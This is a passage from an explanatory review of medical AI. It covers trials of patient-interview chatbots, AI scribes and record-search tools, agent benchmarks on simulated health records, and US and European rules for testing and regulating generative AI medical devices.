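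The same result means there was no sign of better decisions. Specialists may have reached the same conclusions faster, which would still be valuable in a crowded hospital. But many of the notes were too sparse to learn much from. PreA's diagnoses substantially agreed with the specialists' in 67% of cases and disagreed in only a few per cent. In most of the remaining cases, the specialist had not recorded a diagnosis.

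Reviewers rated PreA's diagnoses at 4.49 out of 5 for quality and the specialists' notes at 2.49. This comparison is unfair to the specialists because it included blank notes and left out the cases in which PreA and the specialist disagreed. The ratings are stronger evidence that PreA could help with paperwork than that it diagnoses better than specialists.

None of the trial's main outcomes measured whether patients received the right treatment or recovered.

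### Designing a chatbot with the people who will use it

Tao and colleagues credit much of PreA's success to co-design, which means developing a product with its future users. They had 120 patients and carers, 36 community health workers, 15 physicians and 38 nurses from 11 provinces try to provoke bad answers, and revised the chatbot in response. Partly on users' advice, they aimed for only eight to ten exchanges per chat and focused on the most informative questions, which roughly halved the length of the chats in pilot tests. Patients could type or speak, and a relative could take part.

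The results suggest that PreA was easy to use. Consultations were shorter at every level of education and income. Help from an assistant made no detectable difference to their length. The averages with and without help were two seconds apart, and the published figures make a true difference of more than about 20 seconds unlikely. In Boston, by contrast, some patients needed guidance just to log in and share their screen, partly because of the supervision.

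Tao and colleagues conclude that PreA can operate autonomously. In this trial, that meant only that patients could use it without an assistant, because every patient still saw a specialist.

The evidence that co-design caused the benefits is weaker. Before the trial, the team used 300 simulated patients to compare the co-designed PreA chatbot with a version trained further on 515 recorded consultations from Chinese clinics. Experts rated the original's diagnoses at 4.67 out of 5 and the retrained version's at 2.47. The retrained version reproduced the habits of hurried doctors, such as skipping important questions, and gave no diagnosis in 30% of cases.

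This is useful evidence against training a chatbot on whatever consultations are available. Both versions started from the co-designed chatbot, so measuring the effect of co-design would have required another version built without the users' advice. The expert panel had also helped to refine PreA, so the co-designed version may have suited their preferences, even though they didn't know which version they were rating.

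*A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (*Nature Health*, 2026) describes a second randomised trial, which tested a chatbot called P&P Care. Community members and researchers designed the chatbot together by playing each other's roles. The trial had 2,113 participants from urban and rural areas in 11 Chinese provinces. Both groups had a consultation, but one group first received e-learning through P&P Care. The main outcome, a health awareness score, averaged 2.95 with e-learning and 2.34 without it. The difference of 0.61 is about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary), a moderate effect that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

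Preparatory e-learning raised health awareness scores in the trial, but this doesn't establish that the chatbot gave good advice. The trial also didn't compare the chatbot with one designed without community members, so it can't show whether their involvement made it better. Health awareness is only a proxy for better care, since people who know more about health don't always get it.

A problem during development gives more direct evidence of what users can contribute. In *Building a primary care chatbot with people, not for them*, the developers recall that only 40% of consultations were completed in areas with slow, unstable internet. They then made the chatbot use less data on poor connections and let people do essential tasks offline. A benchmark could not have revealed this problem because it sends questions to the model over a reliable connection.

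### Which features made the difference

AMIE and PreA led the conversation by asking questions chosen to fill gaps, whereas participants in the Oxford trial had to decide for themselves what to tell the chatbot. AMIE's supervisors said it could steer a rambling account back to the important details.

The chatbots also had the narrower task of preparing patients for an appointment, whereas the Oxford participants had to decide whether to seek care at all. A wrong suggestion was therefore less likely to keep someone at home. Of the 100 patients who finished a chat with AMIE, 98 went to their appointment. Of the other two, one had recovered, and one had her video visit cancelled by the clinic because she was outside Massachusetts.

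Finally, a clinician received the output. Participants in the Oxford study often failed to pick out a correct suggestion from the chatbot's list, but a doctor can recognise one more easily, ask about missing facts and examine the patient.

These are plausible reasons for the better results, but no trial has tested them separately. Tao and colleagues' randomized trial shows that the chat and report together shortened consultations. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, a review of chatbots that question patients before a visit, points out that the reports also suggested diagnoses and tests, which goes well beyond history-taking. Those suggestions may have mattered most. Of the 72 specialists who found PreA useful for decisions, 63 named the suggested diagnoses among its most valuable features, and 56 named the history.

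Tao and colleagues' explanation is that the report lets specialists take in a patient's story faster. Patients may also have told their story more efficiently because they had just rehearsed it with the chatbot. A trial could distinguish between these explanations by having all patients use PreA and randomly varying what the specialist receives: no report, the history alone, or the history with suggested diagnoses and tests. Another group could fill in a paper questionnaire instead, which would show how much of the benefit requires a chatbot.

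## AI note-writing and record search inside hospital software

Staff at the Boston clinic had to email AMIE's transcripts to doctors because the chatbot was not connected to the record software. Other AI tools work inside that software. AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the note, and record-search tools answer questions about a patient's chart. Both have to fetch the right data and put their output where the next clinician or program will look for it.

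### From conversation to record entry

An AI scribe typically works in five steps:

1. A phone or computer records the visit.
2. Speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript.
3. A language model turns the transcript into a draft note with the usual headings.
4. The clinician corrects the draft and signs it.
5. The software files the note in the EHR, sometimes with suggested billing codes.

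Speech recognition can confuse two drug names or miss a quiet voice. Developers often report the share of words the software gets wrong, but *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* (Haimovich and Fazel, 2026) points out that one wrong dose may matter more than several harmless errors.

An AI scribe can write a wrong note even from a perfect transcript. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a preprint from August 2026 in which Fox, Markham and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one test scenario, the clinician suggested a thumb splint and then decided on a wrist brace instead, but one scribe's note recorded the thumb splint as applied.

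Information in a correct note can also fail to reach the right part of the record. Suppose a patient mentions that penicillin once gave her a rash, and the note lists this under "history". Prescribing software usually checks a separate, coded allergy list. If nobody adds penicillin to that list, the next doctor who prescribes it will get no warning.

Omissions are especially hard to catch when editing. If the draft leaves out a medication that the patient mentioned in passing, nothing on the screen looks wrong, so the clinician will notice only if they remember it. Haimovich and Fazel want clinicians to check drugs, doses, allergies, negatives (such as "no chest pain"), left and right, and the plan before signing. These checks take time. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, describes a study of 710 emergency visits in which doctors typed more of the note themselves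 and spent longer in the notes section of the record with an AI scribe than with a human one.

### Invented findings in Ontario's purchasing test

Ontario's purchasing agency tested scribes before it approved 20 suppliers whose products health workers could buy. Each supplier received the same two simulated recordings and sent back its system's notes, which medical professionals then assessed. Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports what they found in the notes of the approved systems:

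- 9 of 20 contained invented material, such as "no masses found" when nobody had discussed masses
- 12 of 20 named a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed
- 17 of 20 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one recording

With only two recordings, a single hard-to-hear drug name could account for most of the 12, so the figure doesn't mean that scribes get the drug wrong in 60% of visits. But suppliers produced the notes without assessors watching, and could have run the recordings several times and sent the best result. Note accuracy made up only 4% of the score, compared with 30% for having a presence in Ontario, and a supplier could score zero for accuracy and still be approved.

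Will Falk, a consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), objects that the tests are several years old and that newer systems are better. The purchasing arrangement began in April 2025, so the tested versions are at least 20 months old. The results are best read as a record of older versions and a warning about approving software without a minimum accuracy score.

### Two randomised trials in 2025

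*NEJM AI* published two randomised trials of AI scribes in 2025. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which 238 physicians from 14 specialties used Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla or no scribe between November 2024 and January 2025. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, Afshar and Baumann (2026) describe a trial of a scribe called Abridge with 66 practitioners in Wisconsin. The practitioners all received the scribe in three randomly assigned waves, a stepped-wedge design that compares people who already have the tool with people still waiting for it.

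| | DAX Copilot | Nabla | Abridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often clinicians used it | 33.5% of visits | 29.5% of visits | 71% of notes (median) |
| Change in time on notes (95% interval) | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) | −22 minutes a day (−33 to −10) |
| Effect on exhaustion or burnout | −0.32 on a scale of 0 to 4 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) | Significant reduction |

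Nabla's time saving was small in absolute terms. According to 24x7, Nabla users' average time per note fell by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. The control group's time also fell by 18 seconds, so Nabla accounts for about 23 seconds of the drop. Physicians used Nabla in 29.5% of visits. If it saved time only in those visits, it saved an average of about 78 seconds in each (23 ÷ 0.295). Physicians may have chosen the visits where it helped most, so using it in every visit might save less than 78 seconds per note.

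The trial is weak evidence that Nabla is a better product than DAX, because the 7.8-point gap between them is, by a rough calculation, borderline statistically significant.

DAX users reported less exhaustion even though they saved almost no time, perhaps because they didn't have to take notes while patients were talking. But physicians knew whether they had a scribe, so those who had hoped for one may have felt better just because they got it. Users of both products noticed clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", and the researchers recorded one mild safety event. The most common errors were omissions and wrong pronouns, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*.

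Wisconsin's larger saving may be due to heavier use, but its participants were also more motivated. They had to be willing to use the scribe, own an Apple device and see at least 20 patients a week. The reduction in after-hours work was less robust than the time saved on notes. When the researchers excluded the most extreme 3% of observations, the reduction shrank to 0.19 hours, with an interval that reached zero.

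The Wisconsin trial also illustrates why before-and-after surveys of AI scribes tend to show impressive results. The share of practitioners with high professional fulfilment rose from 26% to 42%, but the trial's analysis, which used the random order of the waves, found no significant effect on fulfilment. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a study without a control group, found that the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% within 30 days. Some of that fall may likewise have had causes other than the scribes.

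An LLM graded 7,966 notes in Wisconsin and gave them an average of 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy. Notes with high overall marks can still contain errors, as the LLM-written therapy notes did.

### Minutes saved in ordinary use

Later studies suggest similar savings. Haimovich and Fazel summarise one of 8,581 clinicians at five US academic centres, 1,809 of whom adopted AI scribes. Adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient time (95% interval 13.7 to 18.3) than expected from the trend among their colleagues. They also saw about one more patient every two weeks. RheumNow puts the extra revenue at $167 per clinician per month, which may or may not cover the scribe's licence. Clinicians mostly chose whether to adopt scribes, so the comparison is less reliable than a randomised one.

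RheumNow also reports that only 32% of adopters used a scribe for at least half of their visits. The counts in The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* show that this figure includes 452 adopters whose use was unknown, as if they were infrequent users. Among the 1,357 adopters whose use was known, 577 (43%) used a scribe for at least half of their visits.

Where a hospital can afford them, human scribes seem to save more time than AI scribes. Mass General Research Institute's *Ambient AI Scribes and Human Scribes Reduce Emergency Physician Documentation Burden* covers 198,000 emergency visits. Human scribes cut the median time per note by 3.3 minutes and AI scribes by 1.6 minutes. The AI notes were longer. Doctors did not see more patients per hour with either kind of scribe.

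AI scribes reduced documentation time much more in simulated visits than in real consultations. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that documentation took up 36.3% of a simulated primary care visit without a scribe and 11.2% with one, a reduction of 69%. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, Tan and Heng (2026) had observers with stopwatches time 169 real consultations in Singapore, where documentation time fell by 15%, from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes. Consultations did not get significantly shorter, but the nine clinicians made eye contact for 77% of the time with the scribe, compared with 70% without it.

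Clinicians also tend to overestimate the time they save, though sometimes by less than it appears. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* contrasts the 13.6 minutes saved per day in the software's logs with the hours per week that most users reported saving. Over five working days, 13.6 minutes a day is 68 minutes, so someone who reported an hour or two was not far off.

### How programs read and write records

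Hospital software increasingly exchanges data in a standard format called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources). FHIR divides a record into "resources" of fixed types. An Observation holds a measurement such as a blood result, and a MedicationRequest holds a prescription. A program reads resources with a GET request and adds them with a POST request. The following request asks for the latest potassium result of an invented patient, number 1234:

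```
GET /Observation?patient=1234&code=2823-3&_sort=-date&_count=1
```

The code 2823-3 stands for blood potassium in LOINC, an international list of laboratory tests. The last two parts sort the results from newest to oldest and limit the reply to one. The server might return an entry with the value 3.1, the unit mmol/L, the date and the status "final".

A search for a patient's potassium result may come back empty because nobody ran the test, because the laboratory filed the result under a local code, or because the program lacks permission to see it. A program that treats all three cases as "no problem found" could miss a dangerously low result.

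*MedAgentBench* (2025) tests whether AI agents can handle such requests in a simulated record system with 100 realistic patient profiles, more than 700,000 data entries and 300 tasks written by clinicians. In a typical task, the agent looks up a patient's potassium, decides whether it is below a threshold, works out the replacement dose and sends an order. If the order has the wrong format, the agent scores nothing, even if its diagnosis is correct. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks that includes an updated version of *MedAgentBench*, the agent gets at most eight rounds.

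*MedAgentBench* (January 2025) tested 12 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and concluded that they were not yet ready to serve as highly reliable agents. Those models are now nearly two years old, so this finding is weak evidence about current ones.

High scores on the updated version would also overstate how well its agents handle new tasks. The agents have a memory that adds an instruction after each failure. *PhysicianBench* (2026) notes that the 300 tasks come from only 10 templates, so an instruction added after one failure may apply to dozens of near-identical tasks. A hospital could use the same method for its own routine tasks.

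Newer tests are harder. *PhysicianBench* uses longer tasks taken from real consultation cases, in which the agent must find information, reason about it, place orders and write the documentation. A program then checks the record to see what the agent did. *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025) has 2,931 questions from clinicians, including some for which the record has no relevant result.

### Stanford's ChatEHR

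In January 2024, Stanford Medicine gave staff SecureGPT, a web page where they could use several LLMs with patient data, but having to copy and paste from the chart limited its use. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, a later tool that opens as a tab inside the record software. The user selects a time range and types of data, such as notes or laboratory results, and asks a question about that patient. Most answers arrive within 20 seconds. For patients with complicated histories, assembling the record takes more than 95% of the waiting time, so a faster model would barely shorten the wait for them.

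About 150 people tried ChatEHR before executives approved a wider launch. On 9 September 2025 it became available to about 7,000 physicians and other senior clinicians, who first had to watch a training video that told them to verify answers before using them for decisions. Over roughly the next three months, 1,075 people completed the training and used ChatEHR in 23,000 sessions. Shah and colleagues call all 1,075 routine users, but only 729 had used it in more than one week. By July 2026, ChatEHR had more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* page.

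Summaries were the most common request. Shah and colleagues split 719 summaries into single claims and compared each claim with the patient's record. The average summary had 0.73 hallucinations (claims with no support in the record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (claims that contradicted it). Half of the summaries had at most one error, so the other half averaged about four. In an earlier sample, typical errors included the wrong order of events and mixed-up numbers.

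Doctors who read summaries in the course of their work report far fewer hallucinations. In another Stanford pilot, 11 physicians received emailed AI summaries of their patients' hospital stays. In feedback on 100 summaries, they reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%, according to Digital Watch's *Stanford Medicine pilot finds safe use of AI in clinical summaries*. The results aren't directly comparable because the tools and tasks differ. Busy readers may also overlook a plausible hallucination, and a claim-by-claim check may count a true statement as a hallucination if it misses the supporting passage in the record.

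ChatEHR also runs seven automations, which apply a fixed prompt to many records without anyone typing a question. One looks for patients who could move to a less intensive hospital site, and another screens for infections after surgery. The automations took work to get right, and in an early pilot that drafted shift summaries for nurses, only one in eight drafts was usable.

### What the savings and costs consist of

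Stanford's estimate of $6 million saved in the first year is a projection, not a measurement. The chat tool's part of it rests on an assumed 10 minutes saved per question:

- 100 daily users × 3 questions × 10 minutes = 50 hours a day
- 50 hours × $120 (a physician's hourly pay) = $6,000 a day
- $6,000 × 365 days = about $2.2 million a year

If the true saving were three minutes per question, the total would be about $660,000. Shah and colleagues warn that the saved minutes come in fragments that people often can't use for other work. They also estimate that the transfer automation's 1,700 transfers a year bring in at least $2.4 million. That estimate has a firmer basis, because the transfers free beds for sicker patients.

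The chat tool's model fees were only about $1,500 a month, or $0.16 per question. Staff probably cost more. A Stanford team that included software engineers, data scientists and clinicians took 22 months to get ChatEHR from idea to launch. Shah and colleagues count the IT staff's time as a cost but put no figure on it.

Duke University's hospitals built a similar tool, Scout, which attaches a citation to every claim. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Scout cut the time staff needed for record tasks by 37.6% in a randomised trial, with no loss of accuracy. A manual check of 187 claims found none invented. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 1.6%. At that rate, a summary with 50 claims might contain nearly one invented claim on average, about as many as Stanford found.

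Scout's model fees were much higher than ChatEHR's, peaking at an estimated $11,926 in one week of July 2026. The fees depended heavily on how much of the record Scout searched. The median cost of a task was $1.51 when it covered the patient's whole history and $0.13 when it covered the last 30 days. Duke phased out the whole-history option and replaced it with a two-year window. This saves money, but a two-year search will miss a drug reaction from 2019 unless an entry from those two years mentions it.

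Duke also spent four months on security and governance reviews. Its training course takes about 11 minutes, or some 1,500 hours in total if all 8,306 eligible account holders took it. AI scribes may recover more of their cost where they replace human scribes. Afshar and Baumann report that after the Wisconsin trial, the number of practitioners with remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35, and spending on those scribes fell by $4.4 million. They don't report Abridge's fees, so the net saving is unclear.

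### Faults that need live software to show up

Text benchmarks give a model the right patient's data, once, with permission to read it, but hospital software does not guarantee any of these conditions.

Duke's security review found that an early, standalone version of Scout relied on the main record software to check which patients' charts a user could open, and had no check of its own. Testers could not extract one patient's data while working in another's record, but Duke still fixed this before the wide launch. No set of medical questions would have exposed the problem, because the model could have answered them all correctly.

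Data can also arrive late, which caused some of the false collapsed-lung flags at Northwestern. Old data can be just as misleading, since a drug list may still include tablets the patient stopped taking months ago. Stanford periodically re-extracts the same patients' records and compares them with the saved versions, which can reveal that a data feed has broken or that staff have started recording something differently.

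If an agent sends an order, gets no reply and sends it again, the patient may end up with two prescriptions. Duplicate log entries can also distort evaluations. Yeh and colleagues had to remove 1,403 repeated entries from Scout's usage logs before counting how often people used it.

Suppliers can also change a product at any time. Afshar and Baumann note that they had no control over updates to Abridge and no notice of them, so the scribe might have changed between week 2 and week 15. They therefore tracked measures such as time on notes over rolling two-week periods and looked for sudden shifts that did not occur among practitioners without the scribe. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that they saw no such drift. Stanford can do more because it chooses its own models. Whenever a supplier updates or withdraws one, the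 team reruns each automation on a set of cases with known answers.

That method doesn't work for open-ended chat, because nobody knows in advance what users will ask. Stanford relies partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but only about 5% of users press them. *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records* (Griot et al.) found that users of another hospital's assistant sent less feedback in routine use than during its pilot. A drop in complaints may therefore mean only that people have stopped reporting errors, so the paper recommends automated checks as well.

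## Standards and rules for testing before and after release

Researchers and hospitals voluntarily ran most of the tests described so far. US law requires medical device makers to give the regulator evidence of safety and effectiveness, but it exempts some software, and the regulator waives its rules for some other software. Official guidance requests further information but is not binding. Reporting checklists and staged testing schemes are also voluntary.

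### From a benchmark to a trial

Raman and colleagues, who split the Oxford trial's losses into task and outcome assumptions, propose a way to find such losses before release. After testing a model on a benchmark, the developer would follow five steps:

1. Compare the benchmark with the planned use and list the differences.
2. Collect data on real conversations, such as messages that patients wrote themselves.
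3. Measure how far the model's score drops on those data, and improve the model if the drop is large.
4. Rank the assumptions about what people will do with the answers, and set aside any that earlier research has settled.
5. Test the most important of the rest in behavioural studies or randomised trials.

For a symptom chatbot, a behavioural study could record whether people choose the care it recommends. A trial could then measure whether its users get treatment in time.

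The first step relies on a BenchmarkCard. The benchmark's designer answers the card's questions once, and anyone who plans to use a model notes whether each answer holds in their own setting. The card below is for an invented benchmark of 500 written cases and an invented chatbot that tells adults how soon to see a doctor.

| Question | Assumption | Benchmark | Does this hold for the chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|
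| What is the intended use? | – | Choosing one of four levels of urgency | Partly: it also suggests possible causes |
| Who wrote the cases? | Task | Three emergency doctors | No: patients write their own messages |
| Does each case include all the facts needed? | Task | Yes | No: patients may leave out a key symptom |
| Is there one message or several? | Task | One | No: the chatbot asks questions |
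| Is the model's answer the final decision? | Outcome | Yes | No: the patient decides whether to go |
| What does the score measure? | Outcome | Agreement with the doctors | No: the aim is timely care |

The card makes mismatches hard to overlook, but it doesn't show how much each one matters. Raman and colleagues' example questions also leave out the model version and the connection to other software, so a card limited to those questions would not have revealed the file-format problem that ruined the kidney model's predictions. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated the cards yet.

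### What staged testing would cost

Raman and colleagues underestimate how many samples are needed to test task assumptions. They say a few are enough, in answer to the objection that their scheme is too expensive. In their reanalysis of the Oxford trial, accuracy fell from 95% to 83% when participants' own single messages replaced the doctors' cases. A developer would need about 100 cases of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting that drop, according to the sample-size formula used for the Kenyan trial. Detecting a drop from 95% to 90% would take about 430 of each.

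Small samples would also make the test easier to pass. Raman and colleagues frame it as a check for a difference between benchmark and real conversations, so a developer who collected very few would probably find no significant difference. It would be safer to fix the largest acceptable drop in advance and require enough data to rule out anything worse. Under the proposal, whoever plans to use the model decides how large a drop is acceptable, and a company selling a product has a reason to allow a larger one.

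The behavioural study looks like the best value. Paying the Oxford trial's 1,298 participants £2.25 each cost about £2,900, not counting staff time or the recruitment site's fees. The Kenyan trial enrolled more than seven times as many people but was still too small to detect a moderate effect on patients' recovery.

Raman and colleagues want benchmark designers to document their assumptions and companies to test them before launch. They suggest that conferences require a card with each new benchmark, and that a public database collect trials and behavioural studies so developers need not repeat tests. Conferences could easily enforce the card requirement, but they have no power over a company that skips the later tests. Buyers could require such tests as a condition of sale. For example, Ontario's purchasing agency gave note accuracy 4% of the score when it chose AI scribes, and it could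 have required a study with real users.

### Reporting guidelines and missing version numbers

Reporting guidelines are checklists of what a research paper should contain. They don't tell researchers which tests to run. Four of them apply to the kinds of study in this field:

| Guideline | Studies it covers | Example of such a study |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD-LLM | Development or evaluation of an LLM for a medical task | BRIDGE |
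| CHART | Evaluations of chatbots that give health advice | Mount Sinai's triage test |
| DECIDE-AI | Small, early studies of AI decision support in live care, including how people use it | AMIE's clinic study |
| CONSORT-AI | Randomised trials of AI tools | The AI Consult trial |

All four require researchers to identify the model, according to Bin Tareaf and colleagues. But in their map of the literature, only half of the 58 randomised trials that named a model gave enough detail to determine the version. For studies that compared models, the figure was 83%. Without a version or a date of access, nobody can repeat a trial of a commercial model or tell whether its result applies to the product now on sale.

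The program behind these figures did not read full papers, so some trials may give the version in their methods sections. Reporting has also improved across all study designs, with the share giving a determinate version rising from 38% in 2023 to 74% in 2026. Even so, the CONSORT-AI guidelines have included the version as a reporting item since 2020, and a journal editor could check for it in a minute. Bin Tareaf and colleagues think that enforcing this at submission would be enough.

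### Which software counts as a medical device in the US

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A device doesn't necessarily need a trial, since many makers only have to show that their product is as safe and effective as one already on sale. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed two relevant kinds of software from the definition of a medical device.

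The FDA does not examine products that encourage a healthy lifestyle and have nothing to do with disease, such as an app that tracks sleep. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) adds that the agency does not intend to examine other low-risk wellness products either. A wearable that estimates blood pressure for wellness purposes may suggest seeing a professional about an unusual reading, but it may not name a disease or call the reading abnormal. The FDA warns that inclusion under this policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

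The other kind is decision support for health professionals. It must meet four criteria, which the agency interprets in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

- it does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings
- it works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines
- it gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing their judgement
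- it lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software

A lung-slide model such as EAGLE fails the first criterion. A sepsis alarm fails the third and fourth, because it gives a specific warning and leaves staff too little time to check its basis.

The FDA loosened its guidance on clinical decision support software in January 2026. Critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that it imposed conditions beyond those in the law, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA now does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. It does not define "clinically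 appropriate". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency made the changes without seeking public comment, which they call unusual for revisions of this size.

The fourth criterion depends on the assumption that professionals who can see the reasons for a recommendation will use their own judgement. The dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, in which convincing citations often misled doctors, casts doubt on this. The FDA discusses over-reliance on software, but mainly as a danger in urgent decisions, and says only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases".

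### One chatbot under US and European rules

The chatbot on the BenchmarkCard gives advice about disease, so it is a device unless an exemption applies. It is not a wellness product, because it names possible illnesses and tells people when to get care. It also fails the third criterion for decision support, since its users are patients.

It would probably still reach the market without an FDA review. The FDA lists functions for which it does not intend to enforce device rules. These include software that uses a checklist of symptoms to suggest possible conditions and advise when to consult a professional, and questionnaires that recommend a type of health facility.

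Whether an LLM qualifies is uncertain. Unlike a checklist with fixed questions, an LLM can give each patient a new response. The FDA's overall policy on such software, *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022), was published two months before ChatGPT was released. Small changes to a chatbot could also bring it under active regulation. According to the FDA's *Step 7 Does Device Software Functions DSF and Mobile Medical Applications MMA*, the agency's leniency towards software that helps patients manage their own conditions excludes specific treatment suggestions, so adding advice to take a particular drug could have this effect. So could adding a feature that judges whether a photographed mole is malignant.

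The same model can fall under different rules depending on who uses it and for what:

| Product | Likely US treatment |
|---|---|
| Bedtime coach for healthy adults | Exempt as a wellness product |
| List of possible diagnoses for a doctor, with reasons, for non-urgent cases | Exempt as decision support |
| Symptom chatbot for the public | A device, but the FDA may not enforce its rules |
| Sepsis alert for a nurse | A regulated device |

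The third row is hard to justify on safety grounds, since patients are less able than doctors to recognise bad advice. A general chatbot that people ask about their health is even harder to classify, because its classification depends largely on its maker's intended use. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the US market used generative AI "in a regulated way" in September 2026.

The European Union would treat the symptom chatbot more strictly. Its Medical Device Regulation of 2017 has no exemption for software that explains its reasons. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs at least in class IIa, and in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation must assess the maker's evidence before sale. The maker's stated purpose matters in Europe too, so a general chatbot with no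 medical claims may fall outside these rules. In October 2026, British and US regulators were still discussing how to adapt their frameworks to generative AI, according to *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

### What the FDA may ask for next

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which invites comments but sets no policy. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, describes the discussion paper's main idea, an evaluation modelled on how doctors qualify. A product would first be tested on benchmarks and then undergo "clinical confirmation", which could consist of tests on past patients' data, a silent trial, conversations with standardised patients, review by clinicians or a prospective study. The FDA would evaluate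 the finished product, not just the foundation model inside it.

This resembles the staged scheme, but the methods of confirmation test different things. If the FDA accepted a test on old records alone, a symptom chatbot could pass before anyone had checked whether patients understand its advice. The agency suggests asking for more evidence when software acts more independently or when its errors could do more harm. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA has not said how much evidence each level of risk would need. Formal policy may take years. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and key guidance followed several years later.

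### When the model changes before the trial ends

According to Bin Tareaf and colleagues, a randomised trial takes one to two years from design to publication, longer than a model family usually stays current. Testing one fixed version gives the clearest result, but that version is often no longer on sale when the result is published. Some findings may still apply to newer models. For example, the Oxford participants' difficulty in picking out correct suggestions came partly from the participants themselves, so it may recur with a newer chatbot.

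Researchers can instead treat the model as a replaceable part and test the service as a whole. They would set rules in advance for when a new version may replace the old one, such as a minimum benchmark score. The result applies to a service that keeps changing, as real services do, but an average across versions can hide a harmful one. Suppose that 10% of people without a chatbot seek care dangerously late, compared with 6% of those using the first version and 12% of those using its replacement. If each version serves half of the chatbot group, the group's average is 9%, so the chatbot appears to reduce dangerous delays even though its current version increases them.

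Comparing each version with control patients from the same months would avoid this. But detecting a difference between 12% and 10% takes about 3,800 people per group, so a trial that replaced versions often would have to be very large.

The third approach is to monitor the product after release. According to Lenz, the FDA's suggestions include repeated benchmark tests, clinicians' reviews of sampled cases and checks for declining performance. Monitoring detects large changes quickly but small ones slowly. If a new version raised the share of chats with dangerous advice from 5% to 20%, reviewers would need to compare only about 70 chats from before the change with 70 from after it. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 of each. At 100 chats a week, reviewing those from after the change would take 23 weeks, during which patients would be exposed to the harm. By then, the supplier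 may be about to replace the model again.

Device makers first have to know that a model has changed. According to Covington, the FDA asks in its paper which contracts and technical controls would alert them when a supplier updates a model. The FDA also proposes letting model developers voluntarily file information about their models with the agency, for device makers to cite in their own applications.

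Manufacturers can already get the FDA's approval in advance for changes they expect to make by using a predetermined change control plan, as Citeline's *Full Speed Ahead* describes. Such a plan could let a company swap models whenever the new one passes agreed tests. It works best when the manufacturer can foresee what will change, which is difficult if another company trains the model.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz writes that the agency has endorsed this approach in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to follow it in practice, and that it may need new legal powers to carry out some of the monitoring ideas.

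### The case against heavier requirements

The FDA received more than 500 comments offering competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging products by how independently they operate and the consequences of their errors. The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device makers and model developers, warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

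Delaying a tool's release can harm patients. Suppose a regulator made clinics with 100,000 patients a year wait a year for a larger trial of AI Consult. By the Kenyan trial's best estimate, the wait would cause 500 avoidable treatment failures, with a range from causing 1,300 to preventing 100. For a cheap tool whose advice a clinician can overrule, release with monitoring looks better than waiting, though this calculation would be impossible without the earlier trial.

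The argument is weaker for a symptom chatbot. The Oxford trial found no improvement in people's choice of care, so a delay would have done those users little harm, while one missed emergency can be fatal.

Heavy rules could also backfire if they applied only to dedicated medical products. People would still ask general chatbots the same questions, and companies would have less reason to build and test something better. But so far, US regulators have seldom delayed medical AI by requiring trials, since companies can often get approval without one. Regulators could also start by requiring only the quicker stages of testing. The Oxford team recruited all its participants within three months, so requiring a similar study would delay a chatbot much less than requiring a trial that measures effects on patients' health.
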